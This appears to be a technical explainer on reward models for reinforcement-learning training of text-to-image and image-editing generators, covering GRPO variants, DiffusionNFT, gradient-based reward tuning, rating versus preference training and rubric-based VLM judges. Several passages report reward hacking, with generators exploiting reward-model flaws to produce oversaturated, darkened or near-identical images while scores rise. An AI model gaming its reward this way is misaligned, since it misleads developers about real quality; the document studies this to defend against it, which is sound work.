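# Reward models for training text-to-image and image-editing models

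## How image generators are trained on scores

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. An image-editing model changes an existing picture to follow an instruction such as "make the coat red". Both first learn from very large collections of captioned images, which is called pre-training. Many developers now add a second stage, in which the generator makes pictures, a separate model called the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. Most current reward models are vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input. They learn to score from people's judgements of pictures.

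Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe a complete system of this kind, which involves nearly every choice a developer faces in this area. The system trains Qwen-Image-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that both generates and edits images. The researchers train one copy of the model on scores for new pictures and another on scores for edits, then merge the two into one model.

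### From noise to picture

Current generators build a picture out of random noise in a few dozen small steps, and most of them learn to do so by flow matching. Take a picture x_0 from the training collection, an equally large array of random numbers ε, and a number t between 0 and 1, and mix them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

The mixture x_t is the clean picture x_0 at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. It moves between them in a straight line at a constant velocity (the rate at which x_t changes with t) of ε − x_0. The network takes the mixture, the value of t and the prompt c, and outputs an estimate of that velocity, v_θ(x_t, t, c), where θ are the network's weights. Pre-training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and ε − x_0.

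To generate a picture, the program follows the line backwards. It starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly computes the velocity and takes a small step in the opposite direction until t reaches 0, typically after about 40 steps. This solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and involves no randomness after the first draw, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. Diffusion models, the older family that includes Stable Diffusion 1.4, also remove noise step by step, but many of their samplers add a little fresh noise along the way. Most generators of either family work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

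Image-editing models are trained in almost the same way. The condition c includes the source picture as well as the instruction, and the output still starts from noise. The reward model also needs the source picture, because judging an edit requires comparing it with the original. In the Qwen system, the model that scores instruction-following receives the source picture, the instruction and the result.

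One more piece of machinery matters for everything that follows. Left to itself, a pre-trained generator follows its prompt rather weakly, and the standard cure is classifier-free guidance (CFG). During pre-training the developers blank out the prompt in part of the examples, so that the same network can predict with a prompt and without one. At generation time the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

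guided prediction = (1 + w)·(prediction with prompt) − w·(prediction without prompt)

The guidance weight w sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used a weight of 7.5 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that guidance raises Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.63 on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Guidance requires a second pass through the network at every step, so *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) counts an unguided image as half the compute of a guided one.

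### What pre-training leaves out

The pre-training loss measures how well the network predicts velocities on noised copies of training images, at one value of t at a time. It never evaluates a finished picture, and the training images include ugly and badly captioned ones. The formal justification for such losses is likelihood, which is roughly how probable the model makes the training data. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that likelihood is a poor measure of visual quality, and that changes that make the loss follow likelihood more strictly have often made the pictures worse.

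*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists common problems in generated images: miscounted objects and misplaced attributes, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. It traces these problems to pre-training data that is noisy and does not resemble the prompts users type.

Reward training replaces the target. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the general form, which is to choose the weights θ that maximise

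average of r(x, c) − β·KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here r(x, c) is the reward model's score for picture x under prompt c, and the average is over prompts and the generator's own pictures. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's distribution of pictures p_θ has moved from that of a reference model p_ref, normally the generator as it was before reward training. The second term penalizes this movement, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The methods below differ mainly in how they use the score to update the weights.

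### One training step

Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. In each step, the generator makes several pictures, called rollouts, from one prompt, and the reward model scores them all.

Suppose four rollouts score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3, so the deviations are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The mean of their squares is 0.5, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.71. Dividing each deviation by 0.71 gives the group-relative advantages: −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update then makes the steps that led to the picture scoring 4 more likely and those that led to the picture scoring 2 less likely, weighting both equally. The two pictures that scored 3 contribute nothing to the update. Real groups are larger. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 24 pictures per prompt.

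GRPO compares each score with the others in its group, so it doesn't need the second network that older methods train to estimate what score to expect. The scale of the scores doesn't matter either, since 20, 30, 30 and 40 would give the same four advantages. The drawback is that 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 would also give those advantages, even though the differences may be nothing but error in the reward model. Four equal scores give no training signal.

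Another problem, described in *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026), is that the best picture in a group gets a positive advantage even when every picture is bad. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 2 give the last picture an advantage of +1.73, a stronger push than the picture with score 4 received above. Bu and colleagues mix in a second advantage, computed against a running average of the generator's scores across prompts. They also found that training only on the easiest prompts in each batch badly damaged the generator, training only on the hardest barely beat choosing prompts at random, and prompts of medium difficulty worked best.

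### Making the sampler random

To make a step more likely, the algorithm needs a probability for that step. For each step from x_t to the next, slightly cleaner state, GRPO computes the ratio

ρ = p_θ(next state | x_t, c) / p_old(next state | x_t, c)

where p_old belongs to the weights that produced the rollout. It then maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A, averaged over all steps and rollouts, where A is the advantage and δ a small margin. With a positive advantage the update raises ρ, but beyond 1 + δ there is nothing more to gain, so one batch cannot drag the weights very far. Every step of a rollout carries the same A, because the score arrives only when the picture is finished.

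A flow-matching generator has no such probabilities because its current state fully determines the next one. Different starting noise still produces different pictures, so the scores within a group would vary. But Liu and colleagues say that finding the probability in the ratio takes a lot of computation when the dynamics are deterministic, and that the generator explores too little when only the starting noise varies.

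Their method, Flow-GRPO, replaces the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), one with a random term:

dx_t = [v_θ + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ)] dt + σ_t dw

The last term is random noise of strength σ_t. Substituting the definitions from flow matching shows that x_t + (1 − t)(ε − x_0) equals ε, so the expression in round brackets in the middle term is the network's estimate of the noise still in the mixture. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) writes the step in this form. Each backward step makes the ordinary ODE move, removes a little extra of the estimated noise, and adds fresh noise. Liu and colleagues prove that this removal and addition leave the distribution of mixtures at every t the same as under the ODE. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so the ratio ρ follows from a short formula.

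The amount of added noise has to be tuned. In one set of tests, the reward rose slowly at a noise setting of 0.1. A setting of 0.7 was about enough, and raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Still more noise ruined the pictures, so every score fell to zero and training failed.

Liu and colleagues also made training more than four times as fast, with the same final reward, by generating rollouts in 10 steps instead of the 40 used after training. The 10-step pictures have blurred details and drifting colours, but they are good enough for GRPO because it only compares pictures within a group. With these changes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 63% to 95% on GenEval, and its accuracy at writing requested text inside the picture went from 59% to 92%. In both cases the measure was also the reward, so these figures mainly show that the optimiser works. *Neighbor GRPO* later dropped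 the conversion and kept the deterministic sampler.

### Training on re-noised pictures

Flow-GRPO trains on the path from noise to picture and has to store that path for every rollout. DiffusionNFT, by Zheng and colleagues, trains in the opposite direction, from picture to noise, as pre-training does. It keeps only the finished pictures and their scores, and the pictures can be made with any sampler. *DiffusionART* (2026) calls these two families of methods reverse-process and forward-process optimisation, respectively.

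It first squeezes each advantage into a number r between 0 and 1. If the cap on advantages is 2, the four pictures of the example get r = 0.15, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.85. It then mixes each finished picture with new noise, exactly as in pre-training, so that the correct velocity v = ε − x_0 is available. From the current network v_θ and an older copy v_old, the one that made the rollouts, it forms a positive and a negative velocity:

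v⁺ = (1 − b)·v_old + b·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b)·v_old − b·v_θ

and it minimises

r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

The negative velocity v⁻ mirrors the positive one across v_old, so fitting v⁻ to a bad picture pushes v_θ away from that picture. *DiffusionART* rewrites the pair as a single target. With b = 1, the picture with r = 0.85 pulls the network's prediction about 0.7 of the way from v_old towards v. The picture with r = 0.15 pushes it the same fraction in the opposite direction, and r = 0.5 leaves it unchanged. A smaller b gives larger moves.

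Training a generator to move away from bad pictures also moves it towards good ones, according to a theorem. At any given mixture, the ideal velocities for the good pictures, the old generator and the bad pictures all lie on one line, with the good and bad pictures at opposite ends. Experiments support using the bad pictures too. When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative half of the loss, the reward collapsed almost at once. This somewhat surprised them, because training on the best samples alone is a respectable baseline for language models.

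In its own head-to-head tests, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The model used no classifier-free guidance (CFG), either for the starting score of 0.24 or during training, so reward training can evidently replace at least part of what CFG does. It is less clear whether this holds for a large commercial model, because the Qwen system still uses CFG to generate rollouts, though not in the loss.

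In the Qwen report, Xu and colleagues describe both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT but say only that their own framework is based on GRPO. Their rollouts come from a 40-step deterministic ODE solver, which is compatible with DiffusionNFT but not with Flow-GRPO as Liu and colleagues define it.

### Reward hacking and the drift penalty

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving what people wanted, or while making it worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the reward being an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and the generator learning to exploit the proxy's weaknesses.

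The drift term in the general objective is the oldest defence. In flow-matching models, it can be computed from ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², the squared distance between the velocities predicted by the current and original networks. In Flow-GRPO, the divergence at each step is proportional to this squared distance. The Qwen report uses the squared distance itself as the penalty, averaged over re-noised rollouts. Both methods have to keep the original network in memory and run it alongside the one in training.

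Liu and colleagues trained with and without the penalty, and both versions reached 0.95 on the GenEval task. But the score from DeQA, a learned judge of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences, the quality scores held up without the penalty, but different starting noise gave nearly the same picture. Quality metrics that score one picture at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

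The penalty makes training longer, but the penalised run eventually reached essentially the same reward as the run without it, so the penalty does not amount to stopping early. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Sending the gradient through the reward model

GRPO and DiffusionNFT use the reward model as a black box that returns a score. But a neural reward model is differentiable, so one can also compute how each pixel should change to raise the score and back-propagate that information to the generator's weights.

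Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced in the ImageReward paper, back-propagates the reward score into the generator near the end of generation. They had noticed that, over 40 denoising steps, a picture's final quality can be judged only after about step 30. ReFL therefore runs the early steps without tracking gradients, stops at a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the clean picture directly from there, scores it, and back-propagates through that one prediction. It also keeps training on the ordinary pre-training loss to slow overfitting.

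Clark and colleagues score the finished picture instead. Their method, DRaFT, can send the gradient back through all 50 sampling steps, but the gradients then tend to explode. A variant called DRaFT-K goes back through only the last K steps, and they found K = 1 the most compute-efficient. Xu and colleagues, however, had reported that using only the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results. The set-ups differ in several ways; for example, Clark and colleagues train small add-on matrices (LoRA) and leave the original weights frozen. Neither paper establishes why the results differ.

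With a predictor of aesthetic ratings as the reward, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, the RL method of Black and colleagues. But DRaFT's approach has two restrictions. First, the reward has to be differentiable, which rules out counting objects or comparing spelled-out text. In practice, this also rules out reward models that run as a remote service, as those in the Qwen system do. Second, Zheng and colleagues note that memory limits and exploding gradients confine training to the late, low-noise steps, after the layout of the picture is mostly fixed.

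Direct gradients may also make hacking easier because they point straight toward whatever the reward model overvalues, a hypothesis that Hong and colleagues repeat from earlier work. Clark and colleagues saw their images improve at first and then collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring image. However, Flow-GRPO without its penalty lost diversity in much the same way, so the evidence supports at most a difference of degree.

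### From 2023 to 2026

ImageReward appeared in April 2023 and DDPO a month later. DDPO treated denoising as a series of decisions, each with its own probability, an idea that Flow-GRPO later applied to flow matching. Its first rewards were the size of the compressed image file, a predicted aesthetic rating, and the similarity between the prompt and a VLM's description of the picture. The prompts were mostly about animals, and the paper left over-optimisation to later work. DRaFT followed in September 2023. The methods now in wide use, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, appeared in May and September 2025. Both papers trained only LoRA add-ons on a model of 2.5 billion parameters. By June 2026 the Qwen team was training all the weights of a commercial generator against several reward models at once. In October, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*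 (2026) applied reward training to FLUX.2 [dev] and to Ideogram 4, then the top open model on the public Arena leaderboard.

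## How a reward model learns to score images

All the training methods above assume that a picture already has a score. The reward model that produces this score is trained on human judgements. Raters either give a single picture a number or pick the better of two pictures made from the same prompt. Either way, the model also learns the raters' biases.

### From encoders to models that reason

The first widely used reward models adapted networks that already linked pictures with text. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text. Each outputs a list of numbers, and pre-training on captioned images makes the two lists similar when the caption fits the picture. PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tune CLIP so that this similarity also reflects which pictures people like. ImageReward starts from BLIP, whose text encoder also attends to the picture, and adds a small network that turns the result into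 one number. All three reward models learned from people's choices between pictures. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 0.1 million annotations for ImageReward, 0.6 million for PickScore and 0.8 million for HPSv2.

CLIP-based reward models are fast, but they don't explain their scores. They are also weak on prompts that combine several objects and attributes, because CLIP encodes the whole prompt as a single vector. Later reward models therefore build on vision-language models (VLMs). HPSv3 still outputs a single number, while UnifiedReward generates its score as text. UnifiedReward-Think writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment, and UnifiedReward-Flex also adapts its criteria to the prompt.

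VisionReward makes the score easier to inspect. Its vision-language model answers 61 fixed yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether the details are refined, and the reward is a weighted sum of the "yes" answers. The weights come from a regression on human choices, and a developer can look them up to see how much each question counts.

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, tested many of these models, along with their own, on two sets of image pairs, Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) and GenAI-Bench. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the reward model chose the picture that people preferred, and random guessing would score about 50%.

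| Reward model | How it judges | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Fine-tuned CLIP | 55.0 | 68.8 |
| PickScore | Fine-tuned CLIP | 57.6 | 70.0 |
| HPSv3 | VLM with one number as output | 60.2 | 70.9 |
| UnifiedReward | VLM that writes a score | 57.9 | 69.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | VLM that reasons first | 65.5 | 72.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | VLM that reasons with adaptable criteria | 69.2 | 73.4 |
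| RubricRM | VLM that writes weighted criteria first | 72.0 | 74.1 |

Moving to a VLM did little by itself to improve scores. The 9-billion-parameter version of UnifiedReward tested here scores barely higher than PickScore on one test and lower on the other. The version that reasons first uses the same base model and scores 7.6 and 3.6 points higher than UnifiedReward on the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, scores 74.4 and 73.9, about as well as the best specialised model.

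Some of the remaining errors are in the tests themselves. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so three experts relabelled it. On the pairs where all three agreed with each other and with the original label, HPSv2's score rises to 78.1 and RubricRM's to 84.5.

### Learning from choices

Most of the older models learned from choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

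P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If picture A scores 3.7 and picture B scores 3.2, the difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the model predicts a 62% chance that a rater prefers A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B, so a choice with a lower predicted probability changes the weights more.

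The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 103.7 and 103.2 would fit the same choice as well as 3.7 and 3.2, so a score of 3.7 has no meaning by itself. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which uses only relative scores.

The size of the score gap is less reliable. If 100 people judge a pair of images and 62 choose image A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.5, and the model learns how strongly people lean towards A. But if the data include only the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even when the two images are almost equally good.

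In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the Bradley–Terry probability to train a VLM that scores pictures from 0 to 10. The scores of preferred pictures kept rising towards 10, and those of the others kept falling towards 0. The model ranked the pairs correctly, but its scores became less and less informative about how good each picture was.

### Learning from ratings

Pointwise training uses absolute ratings instead. For a picture x made from prompt c, with a human rating y, the loss is

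(R(x, c) − y)²

A VLM outputs words and digits, so it needs a way to produce a score between two whole numbers. In the Qwen system, the model assigns a probability to each of the scores 1 to 5, and the reward is the average weighted by those probabilities. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. Then

R = 1·0.05 + 2·0.10 + 3·0.20 + 4·0.40 + 5·0.25 = 3.70

If the rater gave the picture a 4, the loss is 0.09.

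The weighted average matters for reinforcement learning because the pictures in a group are often similar. A second picture with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20 gets 3.65. The most likely score is 4 for both pictures, so a model that reported only its most likely score would rate them equally, and GRPO would get no training signal from the pair. The average does hide how the probabilities are spread. A model that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 5 both output 3.00.

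### Qwen's comparison of the two

In the Qwen report, Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly by fine-tuning the same VLM architecture once on ratings and once on choices, then using each reward model to train the generator. Both the ratings and the choices were about aesthetic quality and texture, and the images came from the same pool of leading image generators.

For the ratings, the researchers derived prompts from high-quality portrait photographs and reworded them to vary the language. Raters scored each picture from 1 to 5 for quality and for fidelity. Quality covered clarity, lighting, colour balance, coherence of style and the texture of materials. Fidelity covered correct structure, physical consistency and the absence of typical AI flaws, such as unnaturally smooth surfaces or repeated textures.

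Raters compared two pictures from the same prompt side by side and chose between them using four criteria, in this order: match with the prompt, structural distortion, texture, and aesthetic appeal. They used a later criterion only if the earlier ones didn't decide the choice. They also marked invalid samples and pictures with distorted text or human figures.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward model trained on ratings led to consistently better pictures than the one trained on choices, with finer texture and fewer artefacts. They attribute this to ratings recording how good each picture is, rather than only which of two is better. They therefore use pointwise training for every VLM-based reward model in the final system.

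The evidence for this is thin. The main text shows sample pictures for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic. It doesn't report the two reward models' accuracy, the number of judgements each learned from, benchmark scores for the two generators or a count of human votes between the generators.

Xu and colleagues write that the design isolates the effect of the training method, but the instructions to raters differed too. When one picture in a pair missed part of the prompt, the choice didn't reflect texture or beauty, whereas every rating did. The researchers reply that good generators usually satisfy the first two criteria, so most choices do depend on looks, but they don't report how often. The prompts may also have differed, since the report gives their source only for the ratings.

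The explanation also has a gap, because GRPO's advantages leave out the absolute level that a rating adds. They can still preserve the spacing between ratings. Ratings of 4.5, 4.4 and 2.0 show that two good pictures are close together and one is far behind, whereas three recorded choices among the same pictures give only their order. Ratings could therefore plausibly help. A fair test would convert one set of ratings into choices, train a reward model on each version, and have people vote on the resulting pictures.

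### Comparing pictures during training

"Pairwise" can also describe how a reward model is used. A model trained on people's choices between pictures, such as HPSv2, still scores one picture at a time. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the reward model compare two pictures at once while the generator trains. It classes HPSv2 as a pointwise reward, so its results don't directly contradict Qwen's.

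Wang and colleagues start from the weakness of GRPO described above, that tiny differences between scores can produce full-sized advantages. They call this an "illusory advantage" and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking. In their method, the judge compares every picture in the group with every other, and a picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Four pictures with a clear ranking have win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

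GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, whether they are scores or win rates, so the wider spread of win rates doesn't explain why they would help, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. With win rates, four nearly identical pictures that the judge ranks consistently get the same four advantages as four very different ones. Win rates can still help because people and models may judge similar pictures more reliably side by side, and because no single extreme score can dominate the group.

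Kan and colleagues encountered the same weakness when they trained RubricRM itself with GRPO. They addressed it more directly, by setting all advantages to zero in any group whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this filter, training collapsed late in the run.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on FLUX.1-dev, an open generator, using 5,000 prompts and eight pictures per prompt. They measured the results on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether pictures meet specific requirements in each prompt. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training on UnifiedReward's scores, and 69.46 after training on win rates.

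However, the win rates came from a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before it answers. Wang and colleagues also did a control run that kept UnifiedReward and only converted its scores into win rates, and it reached 64.32. Win rates alone therefore account for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain, and the rest came with the new judge. On GenEval, win rates alone account for 0.85 of the 3.25-point gain. The control run does support the claim about reward hacking, because its sample pictures, judged by eye, show much less of the unnatural darkening that training on raw UnifiedReward scores produced.

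Comparing every pair of images in a group is slow because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of images. A group of 8 has 28 pairs, a group of 16 has 120, and a group of 24, the size in Flow-GRPO, has 276. Wang and colleagues found that for groups of 8, scoring took 3 seconds per training step with UnifiedReward's scores and 7 seconds with win rates from pairwise comparisons. For groups of 16, it took 5 and 22 seconds.

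The order of two images can also affect which one a judge chooses. Bai and colleagues showed general-purpose VLMs the same pairs of edited images in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice in 54.7% of pairs, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 25.5%. A judge trained for comparisons may well do better, but the request counts in Wang and colleagues' cost measurements show that each pair was compared only once, which would not reveal an order effect.

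Random mistakes matter less than a consistent bias, such as a preference for dark pictures, because each picture takes part in seven comparisons and random errors partly cancel out. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92.

### Writing the criteria first

Several reward models from 2026 write criteria for each input before scoring it, because a portrait prompt and a prompt for a shop sign need different checks.

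RubricRM takes a prompt and two pictures. It first writes a rubric, which is a short list of criteria with weights that add up to 1 and a description of what each score means. It then scores both pictures from 0 to 4 on every criterion and adds up the weighted scores. In one training example, the prompt asks for a writer creating stories, seen from overhead. The rubric gives a weight of 0.4 to the camera angle, 0.3 to the theme and 0.3 to sound structure. Picture A scores 1, 4 and 0 on these criteria, for a weighted total of 1.6. Picture B scores 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 2.5, and wins because it has the right camera angle.

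Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training rubrics. It received the human choice along with the pictures, and Kan and colleagues discarded any example whose weighted total score contradicted that choice. This left about 32,000 pairs for generation and 31,000 for editing. RubricRM first learned to imitate these examples. It then trained on scoring with fixed rubrics, and received a higher reward when the score gap between the two pictures on each criterion matched Gemini's.

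To find out whether the rubrics help, Kan and colleagues trained models on the same human choices without any rubric. The rubric versions were more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMRB2's generated images, training on choices alone did not improve accuracy, which was 66.4%, against 66.9% for the untrained model. Imitating rubrics raised accuracy to 70.3%, and the scoring practice raised it to 72.0%. The main experiments test only RubricRM's accuracy and don't use it to train a generator. Because it needs two images at a time, the number of comparisons would grow as it does with Pref-GRPO.

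Bai and colleagues' Thinking Reward Model (TRM) scores one picture at a time. For a generated image, it typically writes 8 to 14 yes-or-no checks, answers each one, summarises the answers under prompt alignment, aesthetics and technical quality, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The checks depend on the picture as well as the prompt, so TRM can add a check about a strange hand when there is one, but it may also use different checks for two pictures in the same group.

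Bai and colleagues trained TRM first on about 48,000 scored examples and then on about 4,000 pairs. They replaced the Bradley–Terry reward to keep scores from drifting towards the ends of the scale. In their version, TRM evaluates each picture in a pair eight times. An evaluation of the better picture receives a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the worse picture's average by a set margin, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation of the worse picture receives 1 if its score falls below the better picture's average by that margin, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not increase if the gap is wider than the margin.

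On MMRB2's generated images, the underlying VLM was right in 59.4% of pairs. Training on scored examples raised this to 65.8%, and then training on pairs raised it to 67.9%. On edited images, training on pairs raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%. The model therefore learned something from the pairs that it hadn't learned from the scored examples, which is evidence against taking Qwen's result to mean that pointwise training is better in general.

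The figures for generated images leave out pairs with equal scores, which made up 56.6% of pairs for the untrained model and 20.7% for TRM. If a tie counts as half right, TRM's accuracy is 63.9%. Having fewer ties may matter as much for training as the gain in accuracy.

Writing out a checklist for every rollout takes time. Bai and colleagues run TRM on a separate server, where it scores finished images while the generator makes the next batch. This avoids most of the delay, provided that scoring a batch takes no longer than generating one.

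*CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model, for image editing only, that scores edits without writing any text. The model uses checklists only during training. Gemini 3.0 Flash writes each checklist from the source picture and the instruction, without seeing any result, so every edit of that picture faces the same checks. Gemini then answers the checks and gives reasons and scores. Cai and colleagues keep only the scores that agree with human choices.

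Training then uses two copies of the same VLM. The teacher copy is given the checklist, the answers and the reasons, while the student is given only the two pictures and the instruction, as it will be in use. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each score, and the teacher has more influence where its expected score is close to the label. Adding the correct scores to the teacher's input lowered the student's result on MMRB2 by 2.2 points, so the benefit doesn't come from leaking the correct scores.

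In Cai and colleagues' tests on MMRB2's edited images, the answers to a checklist helped a reward model more than the questions did. An untrained Qwen3.5-9B that outputs scores directly was right in 55.8% of pairs, rising to 58.9% when given a checklist and 70.6% when given the completed checklist. A version trained to write and complete its own checklist reached 67.7%, using about 700 tokens (word fragments) per picture. CheckDistill, which learns from written reasoning but doesn't have to produce any when scoring, reached 72.3% with about 10 tokens. Using it as the reward for training Qwen-Image-Edit raised that model's score on the ImgEdit benchmark from 4.29 to 4.46 out of 5, but it hasn't been tested in training with any other editing model.

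### Why test accuracy need not predict usefulness

Most of the figures above measure agreement with raters on a fixed set of pairs, and a reward model that does better on this measure may not train a better generator. Bai and colleagues trained SenseNova-U1.5, a model that edits images, once on TRM and once on EditScore-72B, a reward model eight times as large. TRM is more accurate on every test they report, for example 71.3% against 65.2% on one set of edited pairs and 58.2% against 53.3% on another. Yet the resulting editors score almost the same on ImgEdit, 4.52 and 4.51, up from 4.30 before training, and the one trained on EditScore is slightly ahead on the Chinese half of a second benchmark. The more accurate reward model had no clear advantage, though the experiment covers only one generator, and VLMs judged its edits too.

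One reason is that accuracy depends only on which of two pictures scores higher, while GRPO also uses the distances between scores. For example, people might rank four pictures from worst to best as A, B, C and D. One reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 2.9, and another scores them 1, 1.1, 4 and 1.2. Both models order five of the six pairs correctly and wrongly score C above D. With the first set of scores, D has an advantage of +0.84, so the generator learns to make more pictures like it. With the second set, D's advantage is −0.50, so the generator learns to make fewer pictures like D, even though it is the best of the four.

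The images used to test a reward model also differ from those it scores when training a generator. Many tests pair images from different generators, which are often easy to tell apart, whereas a GRPO group contains several images that one generator made from the same prompt. The VisionReward paper reports that HPSv2 is right on 83.3% of pairs from its accompanying test set, but on 55.6% of 500 pairs made by a single generator, SDXL. The prompts and raters also differed, so the similarity of the images may not explain the whole drop.

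The same model can have very different reported accuracies on the same test. Qwen3.5-9B, with no reward training, has an accuracy of 30.9%, 51.4%, 62.4% or 64.4% on MMRB2's edited images, depending on the paper and on whether the model rates images one at a time or compares them. Readers can therefore use such figures to rank models within one paper but not across papers.

Finally, a fixed test contains only pictures made before it was collected, and training changes the kind of pictures a generator makes. It favors pictures that the reward model overrates, even if such pictures were rare in the test. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward model, the reward kept rising while the pictures became garishly oversaturated, with a collapse at around step 160. The version they benchmarked followed prompts less well than the original FLUX.1-dev, scoring 58.77 on UniGenBench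 against 61.30.

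## Scoring whether an image matches its prompt

The generator trained on HPSv2 followed its prompts less closely even as its reward rose. Developers therefore often add a separate alignment reward, which takes the prompt and one finished picture and returns a number for how well the picture matches the prompt.

### Qwen's order of priority

In the Qwen system, a fine-tuned VLM gives this score on a scale from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues treat it as the most basic of their rewards, because a stunning picture that ignores the prompt is a failure. The score drops when a picture omits, misinterprets or contradicts something in the prompt, and beauty doesn't count. The VLM checks four things, in this order:

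1. whether the right objects are there, in the right number
2. whether they have the right colour, size, shape and material
3. whether they are in the right places relative to each other
4. whether actions and poses are right

A picture that fails the first check gets a low score, however well it does on the others.

One of the Qwen report's sample prompts asks for a comic-style picture of a focused female artist in a textured studio. Her white T-shirt reads "ART IS FREE" and a notice on the wall reads "RESIDENCY". Suppose the generator makes three pictures. Picture A matches the prompt except that the shirt is grey. Picture B has no notice. Picture C has all the objects, but the shirt is grey, the studio walls are smooth and the artist is laughing. Picture B is missing an object, so its score is capped at, say, 2. Picture A might get 4 and Picture C might get 3.

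The report doesn't state how low the cap is. Its list omits style and lettering, although this prompt specifies both and the Qwen team gives the alignment reward extra weight on typography prompts. The report also gives no figure for how often the reward agrees with people, so evidence on how well such scoring works has to come from other papers.

### Finding objects with a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Grounding DINO, a detector often used for rewards, searches for whatever objects a text names. A program can then count the boxes to check "three apples" and compare their positions to check "left of". *GenEval* (2023) also passes the detected objects to a second model that identifies their colours. Failures are easy to inspect because each object has its own box and score.

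For the artist prompt, a detector could check for the woman, the shirt and the notice, but not for comic style or a focused expression. Detectors also make mistakes on simple objects. According to *DynEval* (2026), GenEval's detector often misses clearly visible ones, in both real photographs and generated images. A generator trained only on a detector's scores tends to produce simple scenes built around the named objects.

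### Asking about the whole prompt

A VLM can judge style and mood as well as objects. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduces *VQAScore*, which puts the whole prompt into one question: "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the VLM assigns to "Yes".

A VLM computes a raw number, or logit, for every possible next word. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Jev Rewards*, use only the logits for "Yes" and "No":

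p = σ(z_yes − z_no)

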